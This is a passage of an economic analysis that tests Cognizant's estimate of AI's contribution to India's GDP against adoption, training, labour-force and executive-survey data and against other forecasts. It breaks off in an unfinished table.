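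Most of the argument since then has been about the formula's inputs. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel (2024) used other published estimates for the same inputs and calculated that AI could raise productivity growth by 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, with a median of 0.68. In 2025, economists at the OECD estimated that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to labour productivity growth in the rich countries most exposed to it, such as the US and the UK. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, came much closer to Acemoglu's estimate, projecting in September 2025 that AI would make US GDP 1.5% higher by 2035.

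Anthropic produced one of the largest estimates two months later. It had its Claude model estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 conversations would have taken without AI, and calculated that current models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth if they came into general use over a decade. In January 2026 it lowered this to between 1 and 1.2 points to allow for tasks that the model fails.

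Over ten years, 1.8 points a year compounds to almost 20%, close to Cognizant's ceiling as a share of India's GDP, while Acemoglu's productivity gain is under 1%. Estimates made with much the same formula therefore differ by a factor of almost 30, mostly because of different assumptions about how many tasks AI will do and how much each will save.

Acemoglu's inputs are probably too low now, because they came from research on what AI could do in 2023 or earlier, and Cognizant's own assessment has changed a good deal since then. Cognizant's *AI Can Unlock $4.5 Trillion in U.S. Labor Productivity Today* (2026) reassessed 18,000 tasks and 1,000 jobs in O*NET, a US database of occupations, and scored how far AI could assist with or automate each job. Fortune (2026) reported that, under the new assessment, AI could pose an existential threat to 30% of jobs, twice the share in Cognizant's 2023 assessment.

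### Displaced workers and entry-level jobs

A gross gain is what AI adds to the output of the people who use it. The net gain is that amount minus what the economy loses elsewhere, and only the net gain raises GDP. Cognizant's $4.5 trillion figure for the US shows how easily the two get mixed up. Cognizant presented it as labour productivity that companies could "unleash", while Fortune described it as labour that could shift from humans to machines. It is hard to call that shift a gain without knowing what the workers would do next.

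Suppose 100 employees become 15% more productive and their company cannot sell any more than it does now. It needs only 87 of them. If the other 13 find work where they produce as much as before, GDP rises by the output of 13 people. If they produce half as much, it rises by the output of 6.5 people. If they find no work, GDP does not rise at all, although the company's profits do. In all three cases, the 87 who stayed could truthfully tell a survey of the company's employees that AI had made them 15% more productive, and the survey would not include the 13 who left.

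Cognizant hasn't explained which losses its conversion factor is meant to cover. The factor may already allow for displaced workers, since the realistic scenarios drop at least 90% of the theoretical gain. But if Cognizant set it low to reflect wasted time, it would not also cover lost jobs.

The cost of the AI must also be subtracted. A worker who produces $6,700 a year and gains 15% could produce $1,000 more, or about $333 at one-third conversion. A subscription at $10 a month would cost $120 of that, and if the supplier is foreign, the money counts towards another country's GDP. For a software engineer who produces $20,000, the same subscription would cost only 12% of the converted gain. AI could therefore easily pay for itself in a Bengaluru office but be poor value in much of the economy that the ceiling covers.

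Young workers may be the most exposed to displacement. HR leaders whom Cognizant and Pearson surveyed in the spring estimated that AI already performs 37% of entry-level tasks in India, compared with 33% across the three countries in the survey. If all the tasks take equally long, 63 trainees could now do the work of 100, or 100 trainees could do 59% more work. The effect on GDP depends heavily on whether companies choose to employ fewer trainees or to get more work done.

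Cognizant expects companies to find other work for the trainees. In the same survey, 80% of organisations in India said AI lets employees focus on higher-value work, and 94% of HR leaders in all three countries expected AI to create new kinds of entry-level role within five years. Rajesh Varrier repeated the argument in November, in Business Today's *Freshers are not disappearing, their jobs are changing* (2026). "Freshers" is the Indian term for new graduates looking for a first job.

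Actual hiring is better evidence than expectations. Cognizant hired 20,000 fresh graduates in 2025 and said in June that it expected to hire more than that in 2026. A company can therefore use AI heavily and still recruit thousands of beginners, but these figures don't show how many Cognizant would have hired without AI, or what smaller competitors are doing. The 15% comes from a survey of employees, so it leaves out graduates who never got a job.

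### Falling prices for IT exports

India could lose more than most countries from cheaper IT work because it sells so much of it abroad. Suppose an Indian company charges an American bank $30 an hour for a 1,000-hour project. AI cuts the hours by 15%, and the bank knows it, so the bill falls from $30,000 to $25,500. The Indian engineers are more productive, but the bank gets the whole benefit. Measured in dollars, India's GDP is $4,500 lower unless the company uses the spare 150 hours to earn that money elsewhere.

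If prices fell by 10% across India's technology services industry and companies sold no more than before, the industry would lose $26.5 billion of its $265 billion revenue, nearly as much as the bottom of Cognizant's range. The companies would still have to pay their suppliers, so the loss would come out of wages and profits, which are the part of revenue that counts towards GDP. The loss to GDP would be smaller than $26.5 billion, because some clients are Indian and would gain what the IT companies lost. Inflation-adjusted GDP would also fall less, since statisticians would try to separate the lower prices from the amount of work done, but India's earnings would still buy less from abroad.

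Clients might also stop sending the work to India. Mitra, in *The impact of AI on Indian economy*, finds signs both that AI will replace people who work remotely for foreign companies and that it will make them more useful. Chatbots have already replaced some call-centre workers in India and the Philippines. When an American company replaces an Indian call centre with a chatbot, the company becomes more productive, but India loses the entire contract.

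Optimists reply that lower prices bring in more work. After a 10% price cut, Indian companies would need to sell 11% more to keep their revenue, which is plausible if clients have many software projects they could not previously afford. Gandharv reports that over half of Cognizant's software development was AI-assisted by the end of September, and that chief executive Ravi Kumar S sees a multibillion-dollar opportunity in areas such as modernising clients' systems. Equirus also sees lower unit costs as a reason to expect faster growth in India, because the affected services are such a large part of the country's economy.

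Companies can also change how they charge. According to EY's *AI-deation to impact*, revenue in the Indian industry used to rise with the number of staff, but AI is breaking that link, and clients now judge value by results instead of hours. If the American bank had agreed to pay $30,000 for a finished system, the Indian company would have kept the saving, at least until a competitor offered to do the job for less. That might happen soon, because several large Indian companies bid for the same contracts.

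Cognizant's published results do not mention export prices. The survey could not have revealed much about them, because employees know how fast they work but rarely know what the client pays.

### Gains the calculation may miss

The estimate could also be too low. It appears to count only the help AI gives people in existing jobs, but AI can add to GDP in other ways. NITI Aayog's *AI for Viksit Bharat* (2025) calls for both higher productivity across the economy and new growth through innovation. A company that uses AI to develop a new medicine, or a cheap tutoring service in Tamil, might earn a great deal without any employee reporting a 15% gain.

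Work done by AI agents is also hard to measure by asking employees about their own productivity. If an insurer's AI agents settle simple claims overnight, the clerks may not count this as a change in their own productivity. They may even report a smaller gain than before, because they are left with the difficult claims. Executives might notice the change, but Cognizant seems to have based its 15% figure on employees' answers.

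IANS's *70 pc Indian AI users save a full workday weekly* (2026) describes a BCG survey in which 86% of frontline employees in India believed that AI agents could do at least half of their job within three years, compared with 52% globally. This is only opinion, but it is another reason to expect gains above 15% before long.

If agents did half of the work in financial, IT and professional services at a fifth of the present cost, the gain under Acemoglu's formula would be 0.23 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 9.2% of GVA. That is around $370 billion, more than four times the top of Cognizant's realistic range. The formula is less reliable for changes this large, because a service that becomes much cheaper makes up less of GDP, so further savings on it add less. To achieve this gain, India would also have to find productive work for millions of people whose tasks the agents had taken, and keep its foreign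 clients from claiming most of the savings.

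## Who has AI tools and training in India

Cognizant's GDP calculation depends partly on adoption, the share of workers who use AI, but the company's published results do not measure adoption directly. The closest figures are for training and access. Dhruvaraj reports that 74% of the Indian employees had completed AI training, compared with 56% globally, while business leaders estimated that only 36% of employees had access to AI tools.

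AI training, access, use and regular use are different, and they don't always come in that order. An employee can finish an online course but never get a software licence, get a licence but not use it, or use a free chatbot on a personal phone without any training. Regular use matters most for GDP, because trying a chatbot once won't raise someone's output over a whole year.

The 74% figure for training and the 36% figure for access to tools probably describe different groups, since employees answered for themselves and executives for their whole companies. If both described the same people, at least 38% of employees would have had training but no tools. Suppose a bank has given AI tools to 360 of its 1,000 employees, and Cognizant happens to survey 20 of those 360. All 20 could truthfully report a productivity gain and 15 could have had training, while the bank's executive correctly put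 access at 36%. So the low access figure doesn't contradict the 97% of employees who reported gains.

The 36% is also a rough estimate. Executives may not know how many of their staff have AI tools, and an average across companies can differ a lot from an average across employees. If a company of 100,000 people gives tools to 20% of them and a company of 1,000 gives them to 80%, the average for the two companies is 50%, but only 21% of their combined employees have tools.

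Among Cognizant's own staff, AI training has reached more people than AI tools have. About 90% of them use its AI training platform. Makhana Mornings' *What Cognizant’s AI workforce figures count* (2026) reports that over 55,000 had completed a workshop on Google's Gemini by October, and that a programme from July targets internal deployment to 100,000 employees this year and 200,000 later. The first target is about 29% of the workforce. Staff may also have other AI tools, so total access could be higher.

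### What counts as training

"Completed AI training" can mean watching a one-hour video or taking a course lasting months. In Cognizant's global survey from June, 29% of employees had received less than 10 hours of AI training from their employer, and 60% had received less than 30 hours. About a third said their company's training had not equipped them to use AI in their work. Cognizant has not published these figures for India.

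In the same survey, 72% of senior executives said fewer than half of their employees had received any AI training in the past year. If the 56% global figure comes from that survey, employees reported more training than most executives did. The employees who answered may have been keener on AI than their colleagues, or some may have trained more than a year earlier.

Companies may feel unprepared for AI even when their staff have had training. IANS's *Nearly 25 pc Indian firms feel workforce ready for AI* (2026) describes a report in which only about a quarter of Indian companies said their workforce was adequately prepared for AI, down 12 percentage points from 2025. This is a share of companies, so it can't be compared directly with the 74% of employees. The fall may reflect new demands rather than workers knowing less, because AI agents require different skills from chatbots. In Cognizant's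 global survey, 62% of employees felt expert with generative AI but only 46% with agentic AI.

### Does training raise productivity?

Cognizant argues that training increases workers' gains from AI. Its most striking evidence is that, among workers with gains of 20% or more, 64% were trained and 36% were not. But to work out what share of trained workers had gains that large, we also need to know how many workers were trained overall.

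The table shows this calculation for 1,000 workers. It assumes that 56% have had training, which is the global figure published with the Indian study, and that 17% report gains above 20%, as in the June survey. It is only an illustration, because the figures come from two Cognizant publications that may not cover the same people.

| | Trained | Untrained | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 560 | 440 | 1,000 |
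| Workers reporting gains above 20% | 109 | 61 | 170 |
| Share of the group | 19% | 14% | 17% |

The gap shrinks from 28 points to about 5, but its size depends heavily on the assumed share of trained workers. If only 40% had training, 27% of trained workers and 10% of untrained workers would report large gains. If 64% had training, there would be no gap.

The evidence for training is better among people who reported no productivity gain. Cognizant found that 78% of them were untrained. If untrained people are 44% of the workforce, they are about four and a half times as likely as trained people to report no gain. Training may therefore do more to get people started with AI than to produce the largest gains.

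Cognizant seems to have made the same mistake with spending. It says that 60% of organisations spending more than $10 million on AI training already report productivity gains, compared with 40% of those spending less. It also says that 75% of the bigger spenders expect an effect within 12 months and 31% expect to wait more than three years, but these shares add up to 106% and no organisation can expect both. The figures make sense only if they show the share of big spenders in each group, so that 60% of the companies already seeing gains are big spenders. If 60% of all the companies also spend more than $10 million, the first comparison shows no benefit from spending more.

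Even a correctly calculated gap would not prove that training caused the gains. Trained workers may be more enthusiastic about AI, have jobs that suit it better, or be more likely to have AI tools. Suppose that 60% of trained workers and 40% of untrained workers have good AI tools, and that training has no effect. If 30% of people with tools and 3% of people without them report large gains, then 19% of trained workers and 14% of untrained workers will report large gains, the same percentages as in the table.

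Training plausibly helps, since many people don't know what AI can do for them. But Cognizant sells training, and its survey gives little idea of how much training helps. An employer could test this fairly cheaply by giving everyone the same tools, choosing at random who takes the course first, and comparing the two groups' output before the second group starts the course.

### From large companies to the whole workforce

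The official labour force survey gives a much broader view than Cognizant's sample. According to the National Statistics Office's *Press Note on Periodic Labour Force Survey Annual Report, 2025* (2026), an average of 616 million people aged 15 and above had work in 2025, divided as follows:

| Industry | Share of workers | Workers (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Farming | 43.0% | 265 |
| Trade, hotels and restaurants | 12.9% | 79 |
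| Manufacturing | 12.1% | 75 |
| Construction | 12.0% | 74 |
| Transport, storage and communications | 5.8% | 36 |
| Other services | 13.1% | 81 |
| Mining, electricity and water | 1.0% | 6 |

The three service categories together employ 31.8% of workers. Most of these workers do not work in offices, because the categories include waiters, drivers and shopkeepers as well as accountants.

Newer quarterly figures show no rapid move out of farming. Makhana Mornings' *India’s quarterly unemployment falls as rural work participation rises* (2026) reports that 56.7% of rural workers were in farming in July to September 2026, one percentage point lower than a year earlier. These figures describe people's work in a single week, so they can't be compared directly with the annual ones.

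In 2025, 23.6% of India's workers had a regular wage or salary, 56.2% were self-employed and 20.2% did casual labour. The Economic Times' *Unemployment rate falls to 3.1% in 2025; labour participation and wages improve* reports that 58.2% of salaried workers had no written contract and 51.7% had no social security benefit. Salaried workers with social security therefore make up about 11% of the workforce, or 70 million people.

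If everyone else counts as informal, the informal share is 89%. That is probably too high, since some self-employed people are doctors or lawyers with established practices. *How India Works Today* (2026), by the State Bank of India's SBI Research, puts the national share at 80% to 90%. Its own estimates for individual states are lower, from 62% in Haryana to 82% in Punjab, which suggests they use a narrower definition.

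SBI Research also found that only 13.7% of workers, about 84 million people, are in non-farm enterprises with 20 or more workers. Cognizant surveyed large companies, so its sample must represent considerably fewer workers than that. Training figures from such companies can't be applied to the rest of the country, because only 4.2% of Indians aged 15 to 59 have received or are receiving formal vocational or technical training of any kind.

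These 84 million people are still enough to make the bottom of Cognizant's realistic range plausible. If 36% of them had and used AI tools, India would have about 30 million users. If each user produced three times as much as the average Indian worker and became 15% more productive, and a third of that gain became extra output, AI would add $30 billion a year to a GDP of $4 trillion.

Under the same assumptions, reaching the top of the range would take 84 million users, which is everyone in those enterprises, including machine operators and cleaners. Fewer users would be needed if each gained more, or if more of those gains turned into output.

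### The jobs most exposed to AI

EY's *The AIdea of India* (2025) estimated that generative AI would affect a smaller group, 38 million employees, and raise productivity in the organised sector by 2.61% by 2030. It based these figures on a study of more than 10,000 tasks. EY estimated that generative AI could fully automate 24% of the tasks and significantly cut the time spent on another 42%, saving corporate workers 8 to 10 hours a week.

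Eight to ten hours is 20% to 25% of a 40-hour week, about eight to ten times the gain for the organised sector. The sector's gain is smaller because many of its workers do not have corporate desk jobs, and labour is only part of what companies pay for. EY's chart shows potential labour efficiencies of 19% in IT and 13% in healthcare, but only 2% in car manufacturing and pharmaceuticals.

The exposed jobs account for much more of India's output than of its employment. Financial, IT and professional services make up about 23% of gross value added, according to the Equirus report that IANS covered. If the 38 million employees in EY's study, about 6% of the workforce, produced that 23%, each would produce almost four times the national average. EY also studied industries such as retail and healthcare, so the two groups only partly overlap, but three times the average seems a reasonable assumption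 for the output of each AI user.

Equirus expects AI to reach factories more slowly, because manufacturers must invest in robots and other equipment instead of just buying software. In Cognizant's survey, 82% of manufacturing employees reported some improvement, but manufacturers also employ people in purchasing, planning and accounts, who can use the same AI tools as bank staff. If Cognizant mostly surveyed office staff, its survey would provide little evidence about production lines.

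EY's estimate is probably too low for today's technology. EY based it on the AI of 2024, when agents that carry out long tasks were at an early stage and only 15% of the Indian enterprises it surveyed had generative AI in everyday operation.

### AI on a cheap phone

AI could have a much wider effect because informal workers don't need an employer to give them access to it. Mobile data is cheap in India, and anyone with a smartphone can ask a chatbot a question. EY expects voice and regional-language tools to bring in people who are less used to digital services. Its examples include Hello! UPI, which lets people make payments by speaking, and Bhashini, a government project that collects language data so developers can build services in Indian languages. EY expects a slightly larger productivity gain in the unorganised sector (2.82%) than in the organised sector (2.61%).

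The cost of running AI is unlikely to be the main obstacle. EY assumed a price of $4 per million tokens, the word fragments that AI models read and write. At that price, a 500-token answer of several paragraphs costs a fifth of a cent, so 100 answers a month cost 20 cents. Agents that work for hours use far more tokens, but a shopkeeper doesn't need one for help with a letter to a supplier.

There is more evidence of interest in AI than of use. Free Press Journal's *AI Could Add $79 Billion To India's GDP In 10 Years* (2026) reports that 89% of young Indians are interested in using AI, but that digital access remains a challenge. About 62% of the Indian employees EY surveyed regularly used generative AI at work. Neither figure measures how many farmers or street vendors use AI to earn a living.

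Government figures on unincorporated businesses outside farming give an idea of what wider use of AI could be worth. Most are tiny firms, such as family shops and repair stalls. Prokerala's *India's informal sector clocks 17 pc rise in employment in July-Sep* (2026) reports that they employed 150.3 million people in 94.7 million establishments in July to September 2026, or about 1.6 people each. Retail, repairs, land transport, personal services and clothing manufacture grew fastest.

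Much of the work in these businesses is physical. Suppose the owner of a repair shop spends one hour of a ten-hour day on accounts and messages to customers. If AI cuts that time by 30%, it saves 18 minutes, or 3% of the day. The owner may be more likely than an office clerk to turn those minutes into income, because nobody else has to approve the change and the owner keeps the money. Working owners make up 62% of the people in these businesses, so a relatively large share of the saved time could become income. But the owner needs another customer to fill that time, and if that customer would otherwise have gone to the shop next door, GDP doesn't rise.

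AI could also help people make better decisions without saving them any time. A farmer who uses a phone to identify a crop disease early might save part of a harvest, which would raise output directly. Such a gain could be far larger than 3%, but a survey of office employees can't measure it.

The other limit is that these businesses produce little per worker. Outlook Money reports that they employed 128.1 million people in 2025 and that value added per worker was 156,539 rupees, or about $1,800 at that year's exchange rate. If AI made each worker 15% more productive, and all of the gain became output, GDP would rise by about $35 billion a year. That is less than a third of the $115 billion that the same gain could be worth among the 38 million employees in EY's figures.

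## Why few executives report lower costs or higher revenue

The 75 senior executives in Cognizant's Indian study were much less positive about AI than the 700 employees. Dhruvaraj reports that only 35% of the executives had seen workforce productivity improve, 84% had not seen AI reduce costs and 91% reported no effect on revenue. More than a third had paused or stopped AI projects because the returns were unclear.

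| Executives' answer | Share | Number out of 75 | Margin of error for a random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workforce productivity improved | 35% | 26 | 11 points |
| AI had not reduced costs | 84% | 63 | 8 points |
| No effect on revenue | 91% | 68 | 7 points |
| Paused or stopped AI projects | 37% | 28 | 11 points |

That leaves 12 executives who had seen AI cut costs and 7 who had seen it affect revenue, possibly for the worse. These groups include at most 19 people, so at least 7 of the 26 executives who reported better productivity had seen neither effect. The real number is probably higher, since a company that sees one financial benefit is more likely to see the other.

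The executives' answers don't contradict the employees', because the executives described whole companies in which many staff have no AI tools.

The 37% figure is hard to interpret because a company that stopped one project out of twenty counts the same as one that gave up on AI. Stopping a project that isn't working is also often sensible.

### The same gap in Cognizant's global survey

Cognizant found a similar gap in its June survey of 1,100 business leaders. Just over half had noticed an improvement in worker productivity, but only 32% could point to tangible gains in company-wide productivity. A quarter had paused or abandoned AI deployments, and 41% didn't expect AI to improve company-wide productivity for years.

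Indian executives may be having more difficulty with AI than executives elsewhere. If "workforce productivity" in the Indian study means the same as "worker productivity" in the global one, the Indian share is more than 15 points lower, too large a gap to be due to chance in a random sample. The Indian share that had paused projects is 12 points higher, even though that figure counts only projects with unclear returns.

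Cognizant also estimates that the average company is wasting $4 million this year on AI projects it has scrapped. It took the average AI budget of companies that had paused or dropped a project, which must have been about $16 million, and assumed that a quarter of it was lost, rather than adding up what the projects cost.

### Where the saved time goes

Suppose an Indian insurer employs 100 clerks at a cost of $4 an hour each, and AI tools save each clerk 4 hours of a 40-hour week. The 400 hours saved each week equal the working time of ten clerks and are worth about $83,000 a year, but the insurer could still end up with almost none of that money.

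Some of the time that AI saves will turn into slack, such as longer breaks or a slower pace. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), Suh and Oh surveyed 5,512 South Korean workers for the Bank of Korea in May and June 2025. People who had used generative AI in the previous week saved 3.8% of their working time on average. But those who saved more time did not report larger increases in output. The correlation between time saved and increase in output was 0.008, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

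Suh and Oh conclude that workers mostly spent the time they saved on leisure at work, because many of them have a fixed amount of work to do. Their figures only partly support this, since slack rose by 1.3 percentage points of time at work, roughly a third of the time saved. Some people presumably worked shorter hours instead. A correlation near zero is also compatible with AI raising everybody's output by a similar amount. Still, the survey is good evidence that hours saved are a poor measure of extra output.

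If half of the insurer's 400 hours become slack, 200 are left. If checking the AI's drafts takes 60 hours that the clerks didn't count, the insurer has 140 hours to use. For some tasks, checking and writing instructions for the AI can take more time than the AI saves. In the Korean survey, 10 of the 156 tasks that Suh and Oh analysed took more time with AI, mainly physical coordination and handling customers' complaints.

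The clerks could spend the 140 hours assessing more claims, but customers will wait just as long for their money if the payments team can't keep up. *Genpact Study Finds the Real AI Challenge Begins After Deployment* (Mills, 2026) describes a life sciences company that gave AI tools to individual scientists. After a year the scientists were seeing benefits, but the company was not getting products to market faster, as it had wanted. It then worked with the scientists to build a shared AI agent that draws on about 10,000 existing procedures to help them design experimental methods.

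Alternatively, the clerks could use the time to do their work better, for example by writing clearer letters or rechecking doubtful claims. Customers would benefit, but the insurer's revenue would stay the same unless it charged more or attracted new business.

The insurer's costs fall only if it employs fewer clerks or avoids hiring more, because saving the clerks time doesn't change their pay. Few companies adopt AI mainly to do this. *The AI and labor landscape 2026* (De Lima, Johnston and Malin, 2026) reports that 59% of companies that had invested in AI were aiming for higher employee productivity and only 24% for a smaller headcount. In a 2025 survey of Indian companies by EY and the Confederation of Indian Industry (CII), a business association, only 2% reported small cuts to their permanent staff because of generative AI and 1% reported major layoffs. If most companies keep their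 staff, it is unsurprising that 84% of the executives had seen no reduction in costs.

Even if the insurer uses all 140 hours to avoid hiring, it saves only about $29,000 a year. AI tools at $20 a month for each clerk would cost $24,000 a year, leaving $5,000 of the original $83,000.

Low wages make this problem worse in India. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026), Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues found that the median large US company expected to spend $258 per employee on AI in 2026. Saving 7 hours a year would more than cover that for an employee who costs $40 an hour, but a clerk who costs $4 an hour would have to save about 65. Companies also have limited control over the bill. Deloitte's *North American CFOs cite AI cost-governance gaps in third-quarter 2026 survey* (2026) reports that most organisations would need at least several business days to pause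 their use of AI if costs exceeded the approved limit.

### Why flat accounts don't rule out a gain in GDP

A company can produce more without earning more. If competition forces an insurer to cut its prices by 9% and it sells 10% more policies as a result, its revenue hardly changes. Inflation-adjusted GDP still rises because the country produces more insurance. If quality improves while the price stays the same, statisticians can also count the improvement as extra output, though this is difficult in services and they probably miss much of the improvement there.

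The effect may also be too small for an executive to notice. Suppose 36% of a company's employees use AI, each gains 15%, and a third of the gain turns into output. The extra work is worth 1.8% of the pay bill. If pay is a quarter of revenue, as Cognizant assumed for large companies worldwide, that is 0.45% of revenue. An executive whose sales vary by 5% a year could reasonably answer that AI had made no difference. Yet the bottom of Cognizant's range for India, $28 billion a year, is only 0.7% of GDP, so many gains too small to notice could add up to a meaningful part of that $28 billion.

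Company accounts can also overstate AI's benefit to the economy. In the survey by EY and CII, 64% of companies said generative AI had displaced some work that was previously outsourced or standardised. If another Indian company used to do that work, the customer's saving is also that company's lost revenue. Given how many companies had displaced such work, it's a little surprising that so few executives in Cognizant's survey had seen lower costs. Perhaps the savings were small, or the companies spent them on AI.

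The executives' answers make it unlikely that conversion is already high in these companies, though it could be above zero.

### What other surveys of companies found

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the recent surveys, found even less effect than Cognizant did. It covered nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and Macquarie University asked the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. A British research council, an American foundation and a Stanford University programme paid for it. None of these institutions or funders has an obvious interest in selling AI.

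NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that 89% of executives had seen no effect on labour productivity over the past three years, and that the average boost was 0.29%. Some of their companies didn't use AI. If all of those companies reported no effect, then about 84% of the companies that did use AI also reported none.

The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. American executives expected a 2.3% gain, while the roughly 3,000 American employees the researchers also surveyed expected 0.9%. In India, Cognizant found that employees were more positive than executives. The questions differed, since the Americans were forecasting and the Indians were describing results so far, but the contrast is another reason to suspect that the employees Cognizant surveyed were unusually keen on AI.

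Baslandze and colleagues surveyed 734 American finance executives in late 2025, through Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta. They asked directly how much AI had changed output per worker, and also calculated an implied productivity gain by subtracting AI's reported effect on employment from its reported effect on revenue. If AI raised a company's revenue by 1% and cut its staff by 0.5%, for example, the implied gain was 1.5%.

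The productivity gain implied by executives' revenue and headcount figures averaged 0.6% in 2025, and their forecasts implied 1.8% for 2026. When asked about productivity directly, the same executives gave higher figures for both years. Executives, like employees, therefore report more productivity than revenue and headcount imply.

S&P Global, which sells financial data and research, found a larger share of companies with higher revenue than Cognizant did. It asked businesses in about a dozen countries, including India, about AI's effects in 2025, and reported the share that had seen an increase minus the share that had seen a decrease. De Lima and colleagues report +40 points for productivity and +22 for revenue, about double the figures for 2024. At least 22% of respondents must therefore have seen higher revenue because of AI, compared with at most 9% of the executives in Cognizant's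 Indian study. These figures don't measure the size of the gains, so a company that earned 0.1% more counts as much as one that earned 20% more.

In a separate S&P Global survey of around 1,000 organisations that had invested in AI, respondents estimated that 46% of the AI projects they had launched in the past year were on track to pay for themselves within 12 months, but that only 37% were live and delivering value.

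Genpact, which like Cognizant runs business processes for other companies and sells AI services, reports a similar figure. Its survey of 2,005 executives in 17 industries found that 49% of the AI projects they had funded over two years had delivered the expected value. Mills notes in Newsweek that these are the executives' own assessments. The article also advertises a webinar that Genpact sponsors.

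The survey by EY and CII is the most favourable of these surveys and the only one devoted to India. It covered just over 200 business leaders, of whom 47% said they had several generative AI applications in use and 76% expected a significant effect on their business. EY contrasts these results with a widely quoted claim from MIT that 95% of generative AI pilots fail. EY sells AI consulting, and Rajiv Memani, who heads EY in India, was also president of CII.

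But EY mostly asked about adoption and expectations, so its results are compatible with Cognizant's. A company can use five AI applications without earning any extra revenue. More than half of the companies had also moved fewer than 10% of their pilot projects into regular use, and only 19% had moved more than a fifth. EY's executive summary gives that last figure as "nearly half", which doesn't match its chart.

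### Delay, poor measurement, weak data or overstated gains

Companies may need time to reorganise. Suppose five of a company's 100 employees spend a year redesigning how it handles claims with AI. The company pays the same wages but produces 5% less that year. Its accounts treat the five salaries as an expense rather than an investment in a better process. The next year, all 100 employees return to their usual work and, with the new process, produce 8% more than they originally did. Measured productivity falls before it rises, which economists call the productivity J-curve.

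Something like this seems to have happened with computers. The economist Robert Solow said in 1987 that they were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and American productivity growth picked up in the late 1990s. Many companies have not yet begun the equivalent work for AI. In *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026), executives say that most companies don't know what to do after giving workers the tools. In Genpact's survey, only 9% of respondents said they had completed a major change to how their organisation operates.

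Baslandze and colleagues favour delay as an explanation, partly because the gains executives reported for 2025 closely match those implied by their revenue and staffing forecasts for 2026. The match is suggestive, but the same executives gave both answers and may have been too optimistic in both. The study also found that most AI spending is modest and goes on things like subscriptions. Companies that have only bought subscriptions have probably not gone through much of a J-curve, and they may wait a long time for the rise if they never reorganise.

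If delay is the main problem, companies that adopted AI early should pull ahead, but so far the evidence that they do is weak. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) compared large American companies from 2016 to 2025 and found that those using AI more deeply did not consistently have higher revenue per employee. The comparison could hide a benefit, because companies with less productive staff may be more eager to adopt AI.

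AI's effect on the whole US economy was also hard to find this year. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI has had a small effect on productivity growth and that the recent pickup probably has older causes. They did most of the analysis in June. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) found that companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, though the effect is unclear in national data.

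Poor measurement is almost certainly part of the reason. Only 15% of the executives in Genpact's survey had fully connected their AI spending to profits and losses, and just under half of the leaders in Cognizant's global survey said they weren't effectively linking theirs to business value. Companies that can't trace a project's benefits will find its returns unclear even if it works. Cognizant said India needs to measure business outcomes better.

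In its global study, Cognizant mainly attributes this to companies' weak data and lack of computing power. AI that can't reliably find a customer's records isn't much use to a clerk. Among companies that said their data reliability needed improvement, 38.7% had abandoned a deployment, nearly double the rate among those that rated it good. In the EY and CII survey, 78% named data and the difficulty of connecting AI to existing systems as a major challenge.

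However, the same leaders rated both their technology and their results from AI. Someone who is pleased with their company will tend to give high marks to both, and well-run companies may have better data and better results for other reasons. Cognizant also has a commercial interest in blaming poor technology, because it sells services to fix it. The differences are also modest. Leaders who rated every part of their technology as good or excellent put the average productivity gain at 15.6%, compared with 12.5% where at least one part needed improvement. A 3-point difference can't explain why nine in ten Indian executives saw no effect on revenue.

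The simplest explanation is that employees overstate their gains. Suh and Oh asked Korean workers how much time AI saved on each of their tasks, and the average was 3.8%, a quarter of Cognizant's 15%. If 36% of a company's staff saved 3.8% of their time, the company would save 1.4% of its working hours, worth about 0.3% of revenue if pay is a quarter of revenue. Few executives would notice that, even if the company used all the time saved. Overstatement and limited access could account for most of the Indian results without any delay. But the Korean workers were using the AI available in mid-2025, so the true gain is probably larger now.

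An insurer with 40 similar branches could learn a good deal about the reasons within a year. It could choose 20 branches at random to receive AI tools, and improve the data systems in 10 branches with the tools and 10 without. It would then record how long each report takes, how many claims each branch settles per paid hour, and how much each branch spends. It would also ask the clerks how much they think they have gained.

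If the clerks say they have gained 15% but their reports take as long as before, they are overstating the gain. If the reports get faster but the branches settle no more claims, the time saved is going into slack, checking or a queue at another stage. If the branches settle more claims per hour but costs and revenue don't change, that would suggest that prices have fallen or staffing hasn't adjusted. If AI helps only the branches with better data, Cognizant is right about infrastructure. If the benefit keeps growing from month to month, the companies that see no benefit today may be too early in their use of AI.

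## How the estimate compares with others

Most published estimates of what AI could add to India's economy are several times larger than $84 billion a year, the top of Cognizant's realistic range. IBM and the consulting firm PwC, for example, each give more than $500 billion. Part of the gap reflects different views of AI, but much of it arises because the estimates count different things.

### Yearly amounts, totals and "value"

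Suppose AI adds $10 billion to a country's GDP in the first year, $20 billion in the second, and so on up to $100 billion in the tenth. A newspaper could truthfully report that AI will add $100 billion a year by the end of the decade, or that it will add a total of $550 billion over the decade. A headline such as "AI to add $100 billion in ten years" doesn't make clear whether the figure is an annual amount or a ten-year total.

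The dollar figures can also measure different things. Suppose an insurer pays its clerks $1 million a year for tasks that AI could do. An estimate of the wages of exposed tasks would include the full $1 million. If the insurer gives half of those tasks to AI, at a cost of $100,000, and cuts its wage bill to match, it saves $400,000. GDP could rise by more or less than that, depending on what the clerks do next. "Economic value" has no standard definition and can include business that one company wins from another, which adds nothing to GDP.

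A forecast is what someone expects to happen, while a scenario is what would happen under certain assumptions, however likely they are. An upper limit, like Cognizant's $830 billion, does not account for any obstacles. The target year also affects the comparison because India's economy is growing quickly. A gain of 2% of GDP is worth $80 billion today, but it would be worth $132 billion in 2035 if India's GDP reached the $6.6 trillion that NITI Aayog projects.

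### Cognizant's own figures

Cognizant has published four other large dollar figures for AI since the start of 2024, and only one is an estimate of extra GDP under different levels of adoption.

| Cognizant's figure | What it measures | Kind of figure | Date it applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
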